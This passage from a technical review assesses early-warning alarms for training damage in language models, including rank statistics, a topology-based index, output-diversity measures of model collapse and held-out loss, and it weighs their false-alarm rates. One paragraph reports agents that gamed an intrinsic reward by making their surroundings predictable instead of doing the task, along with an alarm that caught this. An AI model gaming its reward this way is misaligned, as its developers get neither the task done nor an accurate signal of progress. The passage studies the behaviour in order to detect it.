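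The diagnosis can also be wrong. The first false alarm was for a rise in centred RankMe, which would have led an operator to suspect duplicated data in a healthy run. After the domain shift, centred RankMe ended slightly above its starting value in every run, even in runs where the first alarm had been for a fall.

A second loss curve distinguishes the domain shift more clearly. In the domain-shift runs, loss on unseen GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to about 1.10 while loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98, so the model was improving on the new domain and getting worse on the old one. Both losses rose with the high learning rate and with duplicated data. The two held-out losses, together with whether centred RankMe rose or fell, would have distinguished all three kinds of damage in this experiment.

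### Claims of earlier warning

Other papers report longer lead times, but these mean little without a false-alarm rate. Overall detection scores also don't show whether a measure gives early warning. In the repetition experiments of De Negri and colleagues, a rule that flagged only the last token of responses that reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though that flag comes too late to warn of anything.

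Comparing alarms at an equal false-alarm rate can be hard. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, required each alarm to go off on 3 to 7 percent of healthy cases. On simulated film recommendations that narrowed over time, none of 105 settings of standard methods met this requirement. The closest setting had a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent and caught 11 percent of the collapses. The requirement is somewhat harsh, since it rejects alarms for having too few false alarms, and Mullett did not run this test on language models. Still, the result shows that a method can easily look good when its developer is free to choose the threshold.

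#### The Collapse Index

Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, proposed an alarm based on the shape of the cloud of hidden states. The method links each hidden state to its nearest neighbours and fills in triangles and larger groups of mutually linked points, so that a program can count the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces. After each epoch, the method updates the links around the points that moved most.

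The Collapse Index combines six numbers, using weights that Kalinowski chose by intuition. Three of the numbers measure how many pieces, loops and hollows have disappeared, and together they have a weight of only 0.15. The other three measure the turnover in the network's essential building blocks (0.3), how close the changes came to existing loops (0.4), and the share of the calculation that the program had to redo (0.15). Most of the index therefore reflects how much the network of neighbours is changing, which would also happen when a model is learning quickly.

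Kalinowski fine-tuned three small sentence encoders for 30 epochs to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, using three random seeds. On average, the index moved about 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, the rescaled participation ratio. In two of the models, the index moved roughly 4 to 5 epochs before task performance did. In the third, BERT, the average correlation had the wrong sign, so a higher index preceded better performance.

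Kalinowski measured these leads by shifting the two curves against each other and taking the shift that gave the strongest correlation, so they are not times between an alarm and a failure. The longest lead he reports is six epochs. If every shift from zero to six were equally likely to be chosen by chance, the chosen shift would be above zero 86 percent of the time. In the experiments it was above zero in only 52 to 66 percent of settings, so these positive leads are no evidence that the index gives warning. He also standardised each component of the index within its run. If he used the whole run to do this, the index at epoch 5 depends on later epochs that an operator would not yet have seen.

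The paper gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate and tests no separate set of healthy runs. In a further experiment on databases of dated facts, the index led IsoScore in 30 percent of cases and roughly tied with it in 40 percent, so it had little if any advantage.

#### SIGMA and model collapse

Model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated text, is a more natural target for a diversity measure, because rare kinds of output tend to disappear first. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, monitor it through the texts a model writes. A separate, fixed sentence encoder turns each text into a vector of 384 numbers. If $M$ is the matrix with these vectors as columns, the main measure is based on

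$$\ln\det(MM^\top) = \sum_{j=1}^{384} \ln \lambda_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$. Halving any eigenvalue lowers the sum by 0.69, however little of the total it accounts for. The measure is thus far more sensitive to weak directions than effective rank is. Since the vectors describe the outputs and not the model's hidden states, it measures output diversity, and it works on models whose weights are secret.

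Gu and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small language model, and 1,000 short passages from software documentation. In each generation, the model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next generation was trained only on these continuations. Training restarted from the original model each time in one version of the experiment and continued from the previous generation's weights in the other. The table shows the change in the measure since the start, adjusted for sample size.

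| Generation | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 42 | −152 | −2,192 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

A value of −151 corresponds to every eigenvalue shrinking to about 67 percent of its original size, and −1,537 to about 2 percent. The measure clearly registers severe collapse, but not consistently. By this measure, the collapsing model looked healthier at generation 35 than at generation 11, and at generation 5 it was indistinguishable from the milder case.

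Gu and colleagues add a second measure, an upper bound that allows for texts left out of the calculation. They interpret a fall in the first measure while the second stays stable as a sign of early collapse. But in the continuing version, the second measure jumped by about 1,900 at generation 19, toward greater diversity. If the calculation leaves out even one text, the formula can produce a jump this large only when more than 56,000 others are included. The jump therefore probably reflects a change in the number of texts left out, not in the model.

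Gu and colleagues compared their main measure with two simple counts. In the restarting version, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.73 to 0.33 and had a correlation of 0.93 with the main measure, so counting word pairs would have given nearly the same information. In the continuing version, the share fell from 0.72 to 0.25 but tracked the main measure poorly. The second count, an index of how far a few phrases dominate the text, rose more gradually in that version, and Gu and colleagues conclude that their measure reacts earlier. They set no thresholds for either, so they report no lead time. They also included no runs on fresh human text, which they would need to estimate a false-alarm rate. They deliberately left out perplexity, which was the best baseline in Wang's test, where it was called held-out loss.

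*No Model Required* (2026) tracks the same kind of decline without an encoder, by estimating how predictable the text is over six generations of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This works because repeated phrases and a narrower vocabulary are visible in the text itself.

### How far the negative result reaches

Wang's result comes from three seeds of one model with 0.6 billion parameters. Even if the nine damaged runs were independent, one success in nine would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly one half. Larger models may also deteriorate more slowly, which would leave more time for a warning before behaviour degrades.

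The loss alarm was also unusually sensitive. Because the probe texts never changed, healthy loss barely fluctuated, and a rise of about 0.03 set off the alarm. In the domain-shift runs, the combined alarm went off by step 60, while the damage took 190 to 220 steps to reach 0.30, the level Wang had defined as serious. Apart from its false alarms, the combined alarm would have been useful to an operator without access to held-out loss.

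A larger test from reinforcement learning had a similar result to Wang's. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied simulated walking robots. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, sometimes diverges and produces ever larger values. They measured several signals at step 15,000 and used them to predict which runs would diverge by step 80,000, testing only on runs not used for calibration. The table gives AUROCs.

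| Signal at step 15,000 | Walker2d (31 of 64 runs diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 runs diverged) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Drop in effective rank | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dead units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Here a falling rank did give warning of divergence, tens of thousands of steps ahead. But the size of the value estimates, which the training software computes anyway, predicted divergence about as well. In 24 runs with more frequent measurements, the value estimates typically moved first, by about 500 steps, and in ten of these runs the rank never departed from its baseline. Using value growth to decide when to stop failing runs saved slightly more computation than using rank on Walker2d, and much more on Ant. On HalfCheetah, a third task, critics with low rank and mostly dead units kept learning.

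The most serious objection is that Wang defined damage by held-out loss and used that loss to choose how severe the learning-rate and domain-shift damage should be. His experiment could not have revealed a problem that leaves the loss unchanged, and such problems exist. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes eight runs with identical code, in five of which the agent's reward collapsed while the world model's validation loss kept improving. Pruned language models can also repeat themselves more even though their prediction error hardly changes.

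Output diversity is the most important case. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers of 200 tokens each, and training changes the model's probabilities from 50 percent each to 99 and 1 percent. If the held-out texts contain both answers equally often, the average loss per answer rises by about 1.6. This rise is averaged over all 200 tokens, including the many that the model could already predict, so the loss per token rises by only 0.008, too little to trigger Wang's loss alarm.

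A geometric measure might add something here, but nobody has shown that it does. The existing evidence is not encouraging, since effective rank rose in Tülu during the same post-training stages in which Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity. Liu and colleagues propose using a fall in effective rank as a sign that a model will learn later tasks poorly, another problem that held-out loss might miss. They don't report a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

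### More direct measurements

The obvious way to monitor output diversity is to sample several answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that diversity has to be measured separately from quality, because each answer from a model in mode collapse can score well when graded on its own. Sampling takes much more compute and time than running the model on a probe set. Sixteen 200-token answers to each of 100 prompts total 320,000 tokens, ten times as many as in Wang's probe set, and the model has to generate each answer one token at a time.

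Open-ended prompts and questions about contested values are better suited to an alarm during training than maths problems are. In the measurements of Karouzos and colleagues, 16 base-model stories were as varied as about seven completely different ones, so there was a lot of diversity to lose. The final models' 16 solutions to a grade-school maths problem were only as varied as 1.3 completely different ones, but that may be desirable. The measure should also compare meanings, because Olmo 3's vocabulary stayed varied while its answers converged.

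To detect model collapse, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends measuring entropy and counting rare cases and distinct word sequences after every round of training, with traffic-light thresholds. When a measure turns amber, the developer reduces the share of generated text in the training data and stops raising the learning rate. The proposal requires few resources, but it still needs tested thresholds.

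Reinforcement learning produces useful warning signals as a by-product. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents that earned extra reward for predicting what they would observe. Some learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. An alarm checked whether entropy had declined while the prediction score and the length were near their maximum. With thresholds set from four earlier collapses, it detected all three new ones, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and gave a false alarm on at most one of eleven healthy runs. Three collapses is a small sample, and the rule is specific to this kind of failure, but this record is better than that of any hidden-state alarm for language-model training. The alarm also needs no access to hidden states.

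Task tests are the most direct measure of what users care about, but they need reference answers or a judge, and they cover only the tasks someone thought to include. Developers can also test a model's ability to learn later tasks by briefly training a copy of each checkpoint on a new task, as Liu and colleagues did, instead of inferring that ability from rank.

### What a user could do today

Developers should first set up an alarm on held-out loss, using at least two fixed sets of text, one from the domain of the new training data and one covering what the model could already do. It takes little compute, and in Wang's test it caught every damaged run without a false alarm. If people will ask the model for ideas, stories or opinions, developers should also sample its answers to a fixed set of open-ended prompts at every saved checkpoint.

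Rank statistics are worth logging next to the loss, since both can use the same pass over the probe texts. The log should include both centred RankMe and effective rank, with every token rescaled, and the operator should look for changes in either direction. A simultaneous rise in loss and rank is a reason to check the training data for duplicates. If only the rank changes, it makes sense to run the task and diversity tests early. Stopping a run or rolling back the model on this evidence alone would be hard to justify.

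Stopping training automatically would require testing the alarm on many more healthy runs than anyone has used so far for a language model. The alarm would have to stay silent on 59 new healthy runs before its user could be 95 percent confident that it goes off on fewer than 5 percent of healthy runs. A company that fine-tunes the same small model every day could collect that many within a few months, as long as the recipe stays the same. A developer that trains a large model once or twice a year can't collect enough runs, so it can use the rank log only to decide when to inspect a run more closely.
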